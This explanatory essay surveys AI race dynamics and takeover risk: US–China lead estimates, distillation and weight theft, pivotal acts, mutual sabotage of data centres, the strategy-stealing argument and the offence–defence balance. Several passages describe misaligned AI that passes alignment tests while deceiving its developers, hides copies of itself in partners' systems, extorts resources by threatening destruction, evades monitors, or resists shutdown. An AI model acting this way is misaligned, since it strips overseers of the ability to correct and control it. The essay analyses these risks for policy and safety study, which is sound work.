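AI companies make the argument in a milder form. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes tighter controls on chip exports and other measures that might put the United States 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. It argues that in a close race companies would release models with fewer checks and governments would be afraid to regulate. Anthropic profits if its Chinese competitors fall behind, so its view of what a lead would achieve deserves some suspicion. But by September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted developers to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), were AI's growing part in building the next AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He still thinks democracies can slow down by themselves only as far as their lead over China allows, because beyond that Chinese projects would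 pull ahead.

### How long is the lead?

Measurements of the American lead over China differ, partly because they compare different things. Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed" by March 2026, with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Two months later a US government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put China's strongest model about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. However, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) notes that an independent index showed a steady gap. In July Britain's AI Security Institute found a narrowing gap. Leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is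 Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026). Some of these findings are compatible, since two models may score almost the same on a test even if one came out half a year earlier.

The best estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones in late 2026 is probably seven to nine months. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven months, counting from public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) adds about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The gap may be growing again. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the United States had tightened its rules on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

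A careful company has a shorter lead than its country does. On an index compiled by the research firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta are in between, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, these American rivals would probably overtake it well before any Chinese company did. This is why Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, though he admits that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

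Who leads also depends on the task. Graham Webster, in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* (2026), points out that some users need a strong model they can run on their own machines without the developer's permission, and that Chinese companies are ahead in supplying those. This matters for misuse because a careful developer may reach every dangerous ability first and still have only a few months before anyone can download a model with the same ability for free.

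### Copying and theft

American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk describes, estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation helps China shorten it by about six and a half months.

In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. This is cheap because the stronger model's developer has already paid to develop the abilities being copied. American companies now use more than half of their computing for techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. A company that copies the results can skip much of that trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (2026) describes a small model whose score on a mathematics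 test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. Copying a rival's frontier model takes far more data. By Anthropic's count, five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect these campaigns. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90–99% less data, but it expects them to find ways round the new defences. ChinaTalk suggests that one way is through resellers in China, who pass on access to Claude and some of whom sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Another is to have a model write software, because the customer can see which files it edits and which tests it runs even if its reasoning is hidden. That makes coding the hardest ability to protect, and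 it may also be the most important, because AI research depends on it more than on any other skill.

Distillation is more useful for catching up with competitors than for overtaking them. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden the company's AI division to distil other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* (2026), he reasoned that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead.

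Stealing a model's weights is more serious, because the thief gets the whole model at once. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American companies was poor enough to make this easy. He argued that a rival that stole an automated AI researcher could use it to start its own rapid cycle of improvement, and be less careful about it. The thief would still have fewer chips to run the model on, but it would benefit from research the careful developer had paid for, and that developer would immediately lose most of its lead.

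### Can a lead be spent on safety?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, says the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*, 2026). This assumes China would keep its speed if American companies slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that we should ask how wide the gap would be after a slowdown, since part of China's progress comes from American models.

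Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is seven months ahead and then moves at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress at the old rate. A rival that keeps its old speed makes twelve months' worth and ends the year only one month behind. But if half of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, that half slows down too. The rival then makes nine months' worth of progress and is still four months behind. How much of its lead the leader loses by slowing down therefore depends on how much of the rival's progress comes from copying.

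ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' compute, or their use of AI to do AI research, would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a large cut in compute shortens the lead by relatively little. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-to-1 compute advantage is worth 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so giving up half their compute would set American companies back by roughly three months.

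ChinaTalk also considers a rule that lets companies keep building but makes them test each model for longer before release. A six-month delay would give Chinese companies six months' less material to copy, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. The rule would help protect the public from a badly tested product, but it would do much less about a misaligned model that the company was already using to build its successor.

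The current lead is also shorter than the delay people hope it will allow. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of seven to nine months isn't long enough for that unless it grows or China slows down too.

No one has said how large a lead would be enough, either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none seemed to have a clear answer. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. One way to get further ahead is to let AI systems speed up AI research, which is one of the two things that made Amodei want to slow down. A developer that does this to gain time for safety may end up with less.

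However, there is a good argument for using a lead late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that supporters of racing often say alignment research needs advanced models, both to study and to help with the work. Amodei agrees about the past, comparing a pause in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he thinks today's models are finally worth studying. A developer that follows this advice, though, has to stop when its models are most valuable and its rivals are most alarmed. Even then, the extra months are wasted if the model is misaligned but still passes every test.

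### The pivotal act

Even if a careful developer builds a powerful, aligned AI first, a less careful group could still build a misaligned one a year later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, concluded that the first group to succeed would need to carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. His usual example, which he offers as an illustration and not as a plan, is to have an aligned AI destroy the world's graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. He thinks people can't defeat a superintelligence that is working against them, so they have to stop it before anyone switches it on.

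Whether this follows depends on how AI systems would fight. The case for acting first is strongest if some method of attack beats every defence, or lets a slightly smarter attacker beat a much better-equipped defender, and if that method is also cheap or easy to hide. Nuclear weapons are very hard to defend against, but they need scarce uranium and a large, complicated programme, so countries have managed to limit their spread to about nine states. If an equally destructive weapon cost a few hundred dollars, a ban on it would be almost impossible to enforce, and people would have to stop anyone from building an AI that could invent it. One such weapon would be enough, because the attacker chooses how to attack.

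A pivotal act can succeed and still kill a great many people. An AI that was only slightly ahead of its rivals couldn't quietly melt every chip in the world. It would probably have to hack into rival projects and then watch everyone closely to prevent new ones, and a government with nuclear weapons might treat that as an act of war. This makes it less reassuring to argue that a pivotal act is either feasible or unnecessary. On that argument, a careful group with the first powerful AI can carry out its pivotal act if the first AI to attack can win outright. If no AI can win outright because several are nearly level, then a misaligned one can't win quickly either.

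In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against the idea that the first company to build AGI should shut down the others by force. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he argues that before the company builds AGI, it will probably have other surprising abilities to show to influential people who had doubted the danger. They can then help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

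Critch also thinks the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it. A company with such a plan needs staff who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. They will struggle to work with other institutions and, as the company grows and people leave for competitors, to trust one another. They will have good reason to be secretive. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Competitors who hear of the plan will fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they will hurry too. The company would also be relying on an AI that might be deceiving it. Critch does want humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AI running loose on the internet, but he doesn't want AI companies planning to build them.

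Outsiders may see the evidence and still fail to act. The events of 2026 are a partial test of this. The Hugging Face attack helped persuade Amodei, and the White House accord followed, although it set no limit on speed. This happened without anyone sabotaging a competitor, so Critch's route isn't hopeless, but it has not yet produced a way to stop a reckless developer. If a cheap and overwhelming weapon arrived next year, regulation might well come too late. That possibility doesn't answer Critch's point that companies planning to attack one another do harm in the meantime.

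Aschenbrenner would give the job of stopping rivals to a government, which has a better claim to it than a company does. For this to work, Rendall and colleagues argue, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care about safety after winning, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly might even help a dictator take power at home. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a similar risk, that a few executives or officials in the leading AI project could end up with sole access to the strongest systems.

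### Why a lead invites sabotage

A rival has reason to fear the leader however careful the leader is. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments won't wait for either outcome. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead would be decisive gives China a similar reason to act first.

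In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that China could see the programme's facility by satellite and attack it, and would be unlikely to wait until the United States could dictate terms.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff instead, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would first spy on the project. Insiders or hackers might then corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed poorly. If secret methods failed,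 a rival could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten other targets. They doubt that a state could protect its project by burying the data centres. Construction could take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the steps of escalation clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They intend it to give states a reason to accept inspections, so that states can later develop more capable AI without fear of attack.

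One difficulty with MAIM is deciding what should trigger sabotage, because the research it has to deter is harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. Hendrycks and colleagues are particularly worried about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from research in which AI assists people. But companies are moving gradually from assisted to autonomous research, and Amodei says that AI systems are already starting to improve AI across the industry. If a government waits for a rival to cross a clear line, it might not find out until months afterwards, but if it acts early, it might wreck a harmless project.

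According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it. Both conditions are doubtful. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder for inspectors to count than missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. They are also unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. A developer that loses a training run still has its staff and code, and may only need to start again.

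Secret sabotage is also an odd deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues like it partly because training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives the attacker cover. But a developer that thinks its run failed by accident has not been warned. Another developer might suffer a real accident and blame a rival.

An open attack would make the message clear, but it could start a war between two nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China taking that risk over computing that looks harmless, so each may doubt the other's threats. They think a government would be more willing to take the risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, just as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The threat might therefore become believable only very late, when the leading country has little time to back down and may think it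 has almost won.

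## Would greater resources let the good systems win?

If no developer can stop all the others, misaligned systems will probably exist alongside aligned ones. Many people hope the aligned side will then win because it is so much bigger. Bengio doubts that a majority is enough, but a more careful version of the argument is that if people control 99% of the world's resources and misaligned AI controls 1%, people can expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the future.

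### Copying the opponent

The argument borrows from a game theory proof called strategy stealing. Suppose two players take turns placing stones on a board, the first to get five in a row wins, and the second player has a strategy that always wins. The first player could put a stone anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. An extra stone never hurts in this game, so the first player would always win too. They can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof requires that both players have the same moves with the same results, and that an extra move never hurts. It doesn't work for chess, where a player is sometimes worse off for having to move.

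In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor applies the trick of taking the opponent's place to games in which many players act at once. The players divide a fixed total of 1, which can represent influence over the future. The game is symmetric, so if players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total if it knows how the other players choose their actions.

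Suppose there are 1,000 players and a misaligned AI controls 10 of them, so *k* is 100. The other 990 split into 99 groups of ten. Each group picks its actions by the same method as the AI, and if that method involves chance, each group makes its own random choices independently. The rules treat all 100 groups alike, including the AI's, so the AI's expected share is 1% and everyone else's combined is 99%. The 99 groups don't have to trust one another or share any secrets, but each has to compete as well as the AI.

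The theorem concerns the expected outcome, so a lottery with 100 equal tickets and one winner who takes everything would satisfy it. If people held 99 of the tickets, they would still have a 1% chance of losing everything. That may be a fair result in a game, but it is a large risk to take with everyone's future.

The theorem also guarantees much less to smaller majorities. With 60% of the players, the largest usable *k* is 2, so the coalition can count on only half. In some games it can't do any better. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, which the smaller group shares. Two allies who choose different colours will always make money from the other three, however those three coordinate.

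The real world breaks several of the theorem's conditions. It isn't symmetric, because the two sides have different needs and abilities. The total isn't fixed, because a war can destroy much of what both sides want. People also may not know what the AI is doing. Taylor points out that even if they do, the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location, so it may not be obvious how to adapt the AI's plan to their own position.

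### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano used Taylor's result to set out the assumption named in the title. It is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money and computers but not with a galaxy already full of paperclips. They need that freedom because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

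The assumption is most plausible for ordinary ways of getting rich. If a misaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can trade the same way and pay the profits to its owners. Christiano's idea is that the aligned AI would find good plans by the same methods the misaligned AI used, so it wouldn't have to spy on the other AI.

He admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption, and offers it as a plausible default, partly so that people can look for ways it might fail. He lists eleven such ways. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to true to act on. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. The voters were a small, self-selected group, but most of them were doubtful.

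### How the assumption can fail

Christiano thinks alignment is the most likely point of failure. If every very capable AI turned out to pursue paperclip production, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and useless for everyone else. A milder version of the problem is the alignment tax, which would make an aligned AI less competitive per unit of resources.

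People may also fail to recognise a good strategy, or to carry it out together. Simple goals have an advantage because they are easier for large groups to agree on, and it is easier to check whether an AI or institution is achieving them. A company can measure its profits much more easily than its contribution to human flourishing. Christiano worries less about institutions than about AI, because institutions are still fairly weak compared with the people in them. A company of 10,000 people, for example, uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. He worries more that people will give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

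People might also own the resources without really controlling them. In his interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano compared humanity's possible position to that of someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions never lead to anything, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible. If AI systems do nearly all the work, people could legally own 99% of everything and be in much the same position.

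Another difficulty is that people need food, safety and a liveable planet. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and people can't make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which could be the greater weakness. People can also be persuaded, so if an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. Few owners would want to cut themselves off from everyone else to prevent that. And people want to spend some of their wealth now, while an AI that cares only about the distant future can invest all of it.

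Finally, threats and destruction can give an advantage when the total amount of resources isn't fixed. Suppose people have 99 units of resources and a misaligned AI has 1, but the AI threatens to destroy 30 of theirs. If people believe the threat, and believe that handing over resources will end it, they are better off giving up anything up to 30 units. The AI could go from 1% of the resources to almost 31% without producing anything. People can't copy this strategy, because the AI has only one unit to lose. Christiano also agrees that anyone who wants a lifeless universe has an advantage over those who want to live in it. How serious this is depends on how many resources such destruction would take and how well people could defend themselves.

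### How fast could a 99% share shrink?

Some of these disadvantages cause a one-time loss, while others compound. Suppose people start with 99 units of resources and the misaligned side with 1, and people lose half of theirs in a single disaster. They then have 49.5 units, which is still 98% of the total. If both sides' resources grow at the same rate afterwards, people keep that share.

A lasting difference in growth is much more dangerous. Suppose the misaligned side's resources grow 10% more each year than people's. After *t* years, people's share is 99/(99 + 1.1^*t*). It falls to half when 1.1^*t* reaches 99, which takes about 48 years. The table also shows results for a smaller and a larger difference.

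| How much faster the misaligned side grows each year | People's share after 10 years | After 20 years | Time until people have half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 232 years |
| 10% | 97.4% | 93.6% | 48 years |
| 50% | 63.2% | 2.9% | 11 years |

The margin might not stay constant for decades, and with a 2% margin people would have a long time to find a remedy. With a 50% margin, they would still have nearly two-thirds of everything after ten years and might not feel they were losing, but after twenty years they would have almost nothing.

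Looking after people could create such a margin. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share to people, while misaligned ones keep everything. If the aligned variants give up one-eleventh of their resources (about 9%), the misaligned ones outgrow them by 10%, as in the middle row.

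In this model, people can offset the aligned variants' disadvantage by taking resources from misaligned ones. The chance of detection multiplied by the fraction of resources removed must be at least as large as the share that aligned variants give up. In the example, monitors who caught one misaligned variant in five and removed half its resources would impose an average penalty of 10%, which is just enough. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the AI population, because the chance of detection by monitors inside it falls as misaligned variants spread. With inside monitors, the misaligned variants in this example take over once they exceed about 9% of the population. An aligned majority may therefore gain more by using its size to stop a small misaligned minority early than by copying that minority's behavior.

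### Does helping people cost AI systems too much?

An experiment with language models shows how a commitment to share might weaken. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) had copies of an OpenAI model run 100 imaginary farms that traded hops and barley to make beer. Each farm followed a short written constitution, which at first required it to return at least half its beer to humans. It could invest the rest in expansion, and farms that invested more were more likely to take over the plots of farms that closed. After every round, the model revised the constitutions based on recent results.

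The farms returned 14% of their beer to humans over the 100 rounds, but only about 6% in the last 20. The principle of sharing grew weaker, acquired conditions, or was replaced by notes about which seeds grew best, though few farms became openly selfish. When the original constitutions also required farms to refuse to trade with anyone who didn't promise humans at least 40%, humans received 22% of the beer overall. A stricter rule, which also required farms to reject partners who weren't selective about their own partners, raised this to 27%. But it made so many trades fail that humans got hardly any more beer in total, and under both rules sharing eventually fell to about the same low level.

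Chassang deliberately sped up this decline by replacing 40 farms in every round and rewriting principles often, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how fast real systems would change. Humans also had no power once the experiment began, so they couldn't reward a generous farm or close a selfish one, whereas real customers and developers can do both.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show mathematically how that power could make alignment an advantage. Copies of an AI that share the same weights and infrastructure may all fail at once and then need people to restore them. If people give priority to systems that have helped them, a system that spends resources on people grows more slowly in normal years but recovers better from disasters. In the long run, it may do better than a selfish competitor.

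This protection lasts only while AI systems need human help and people can tell which systems deserve it. Lo and Zhao find that it can disappear once systems can restore themselves. People may also stop checking systems, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits whether or not they helped. So alignment doesn't have to be a competitive handicap as long as humans control which systems survive, but a successful misaligned AI would try to take that control away.

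### Should an AI respect its users' mistakes?

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. Many alignment researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning willing to let its overseers correct it, change it or switch it off. Dai argues that people make many mistakes about how to reach their own goals, and that a corrigible AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that ignores them, especially when unaligned systems are ready to take advantage. For example, people who don't understand a complicated strategy can't tell their AI to follow it.

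Dai gives the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent was getting into better positions, but that wouldn't help him. His only remedy would be to let his own AI choose every move solely to win, without regard for his ideas about how to play.

Christiano replied that the instruction he had in mind was more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than a detailed and possibly foolish order, such as to start a car company because car companies are profitable. The AI would try to do what its user would want after careful thought, and would respect the user's wish to stay in control. Even if it understood nothing about the user's values, it could look for a strategy that was useful for many different long-term goals, then ask the user later what to do with the results.

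Dai objected that Christiano seemed to mean narrow preferences when arguing that the AI was safe, and much broader ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano admitted to using one of his terms inconsistently but doubted that this concealed an important problem. Dai also pointed out that an AI guided by its user's considered wishes might resist the user's attempt to switch it off if it believed the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano answered that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even where they wouldn't prefer it on reflection.

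Christiano's reply explains how an aligned AI could use strategies its owner would never think of. But it gives the AI a great deal of freedom, and people would have to trust its judgement about what they really want in cases they can't check. Letting an AI choose the moves in chess is safe because everyone agrees what winning means and a loss hurts nobody. An AI that gathers influence over the world on its owner's behalf looks, from the outside, very much like one that gathers influence for itself. If people add a strict rule that they can always interrupt the AI, it takes on some of the competitive disadvantage that Dai described.

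### Which premises carry the conclusion?

Taylor's theorem is sound, so the hopeful conclusion depends on whether the world resembles the game. The game's starting point may be the weakest part. In the same discussion, the researcher Rohin Shah agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting among themselves would probably keep their share, but he was unsure how they would get there. He mostly worries that people will fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, in which case he expects unaligned AI to get most of the resources. The 99% also has to exclude human-owned computers running secretly misaligned systems, and people may not know how many of those there are.

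If people do control 99%, equal growth matters more than the exact size of the majority. At a 10% margin, people who started with 99.9% instead of 99% would fall to half about 24 years later. At a 50% margin, the delay would be less than six years. The argument also depends on a small group being unable to do enormous damage with few resources. If one attack could kill most people, their share of the world's resources beforehand would hardly matter.

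Dai concluded from these doubts that if making the assumption true is too hard, it would make more sense to try to prevent unaligned AI from arising at all, either by gaining a large enough advantage to take over the world or by persuading governments to coordinate.

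## Is it easier for AI to attack or to defend?

Holding most of the world's resources protects people only if a small attacker can't do enormous damage with few resources. Whether it can depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending takes fewer resources and is more likely to succeed in a given field. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars used it to explain why states attack each other at some times and not others.

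### Why there is no single balance

We can express the balance between attack and defence as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. An essay on the blog The Course Correct imagines a country that would have to spend three times as much to seize half of its mountainous neighbour's land as the neighbour would spend to stop it. This 3:1 ratio favours defence. If the country tries to seize all the land, the neighbour has to spread its small population thin, and the ratio may fall to 1:1. If the neighbour attacks instead, the country may be so exposed that defending it costs six times as much as attacking it, a ratio of 1:6.

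The essay multiplies the ratios for the two directions of attack, 3 × 1/6, to get a "compound" balance of 1/2. For every 1 its neighbour spends, the first country would have to spend 3 if it attacked and 6 if it defended. Attacking is therefore cheaper, even though the country is bad at it, and both sides have a reason to strike first. People facing a misaligned AI could be in a similar position if they could easily switch it off while it was weak but could hardly stop it later. Acting early would then matter more than good defences.

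Defending against one threat can also make another worse. In the same essay, the exposed country builds very strong walls along its borders. A third country has a contagious biological weapon, which it has never used for fear of infecting its own people. The walls make the disease less likely to spread back, which makes an attack more tempting.

In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Corsi, Kilian and Mallah point out that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They think attackers often have an advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. The balance also changes over time. In the 2000s people worried about easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit, but defenders adopted them to test their own systems. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British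 defence think tank, such tools often do the most harm before defenders adapt.

### Defending everywhere at once

Suppose people have to protect five fields, and a failure in any one of them would be a catastrophe. If each field has a 95% chance of avoiding failure, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 77%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance for all five is 95%. If these are the chances for a single year, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 8% in the first case and 61% in the second.

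otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an analysis for the Existential Risk Observatory, express the same worry as a "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one field, and winning there is enough to take over, the defences in every other field are useless. This is almost true by definition, but it shows where a popular idea about safety can go wrong. People often compare layers of imperfect protection to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If an attacker must get through three layers that each stop 80% of attacks, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. But if the three defences protect three different fields and the attacker can try them all, it has a 49% chance of getting through somewhere.

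This arithmetic can overstate the danger, because many failures are recoverable. Hospitals restore their records after a cyberattack, and countries recover from epidemics. If people could recover from nine failures in ten, the chance of avoiding an irreversible failure in any of the five fields would be 97.5% in the weaker case above, not 77%.

An attacker's chances of success also multiply across the steps of an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that attackers usually have to take several actions to complete an attack, and that defenders may notice any of them. An attacker that needs five steps and has a 55% chance of completing each one unnoticed succeeds 5% of the time. So defenders can have a 95% chance of protecting a field even if they miss more than half of the individual steps. This helps less if the attacker loses nothing by failing and can keep trying.

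### Could good AGIs protect everyone?

LeCun expects good AI to stop bad AI much as police stop criminals. Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful good AGIs would fail to do this in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, and the defenders may lack resources. People may not trust a good AGI enough to let it do what is necessary. The defenders may also need to prevent bad AGIs from arising at all.

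Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thought the feasible options might all be extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on a friendly AGI that was not corrigible, or build an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He thought all of these were unlikely, because an AGI that is both safe and powerful enough is hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use one aggressively, and a mistake could be disastrous.

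More money or computers would help defenders least with deciding how far to trust their own AGI. A defensive AGI that waits for human approval may act too late, but one that doesn't wait could do terrible harm if its developers have misjudged it. This problem remains even in fields where defence takes few resources.

There are several replies to Byrnes. If people control most of the world's compute, they can run far more defensive AI systems than a rogue system can run copies of itself. They can also start preparing before any attack. A developer with a powerful new model can use it to find and fix weaknesses before anyone else has a model as good.

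In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that stories about AI takeover often give advanced technology only to the attacker. If the strongest AI could cover the world's fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest could put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then. This is a fair criticism, but it assumes that the second-strongest AI is aligned and not far behind the strongest. It also assumes that millions of building owners would agree to have the equipment installed, while an attacker would not need anyone's consent.

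The Course Correct acknowledges that some defensive technologies are promising but argues that their supporters expect too much of invention alone. It calls for more attention to the institutions that investigate threats, keep allies together and stop attackers.

### The balance by field, and the burden of obeying the law

The table summarises otto.barten and Martin's estimates of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in each field. They call the estimates speculative, and they wrote about half of the analysis with help from AI, so the last column may be the most useful.

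| Field | Who has the advantage now | What could help defenders | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | attackers, strongly | faster detection and countermeasures | whether detection can keep up |
| Computer security | attackers, moderately | automatic patching, mathematical proof that code is correct | how fast defenders adopt these tools |
| Persuasion of the public | unclear, perhaps attackers | AI that checks claims | whether the truth tends to win |
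| Persuasion of individuals | unclear | AI advisers that notice manipulation | whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical infrastructure | depends on the situation | surveillance, stronger buildings, rapid response | what new weapons AI could invent |
| The economy | uncertain | aligned AI that does profitable work first | how much money a takeover needs |

They also describe a disadvantage that defenders have in every field. A defensive AI has to obey the law because the people and organisations it works for do. An attacker can copy itself onto any server it hacks, spend stolen money, and manipulate people into helping it.

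What a defensive AI may do depends on who runs it. A private security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but do little outside them. A police AI could act only after something had broken the law, and only in its own country. An army or a secret service could go further, but another government might treat that as an act of war. If a misaligned AI has broken no law and its owner thinks it is harmless, nobody may have the right to stop it. For this reason, otto.barten and Martin suggest that LeCun's good AI might not be allowed to fight the bad one.

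The law also helps defenders, as otto.barten and Martin acknowledge. A lawful system can have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Police also have to obey the law, and they still catch many criminals, partly because criminals have to hide and can't ask for help. Parliaments could also give defensive AI more freedom, although those powers would themselves be dangerous. These advantages help little if an attack is over before anyone can respond.

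otto.barten and Martin give an invented example in which defenders do have time. A company's logistics AI passes its alignment tests, then hides copies of itself in its partners' systems. Outside monitors notice unusual encrypted traffic, and others notice that the AI is using too much computing power. People compare the warnings and cut it off from the network. The example explains how layers of defence could work together, but it depends on the AI leaving traces that people understand soon enough.

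### What early access achieved

Computer security offers the best evidence, because attackers and defenders already use AI and many of the results are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a contest held by DARPA, an American defence research agency, in which AI found 77% and patched 61% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model on an earlier version.

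*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American technology firms that had early access to frontier AI with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Relative to those firms, the American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited stayed the same. The share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws, as it would if attackers exploited 10 flaws out of 100 and later 10 out of 300. The result is good news mainly because the firms disclosed many more flaws without an increase in the number exploited. The comparison could mislead if something else changed for the American firms at the same time, such as their use of other AI tools.

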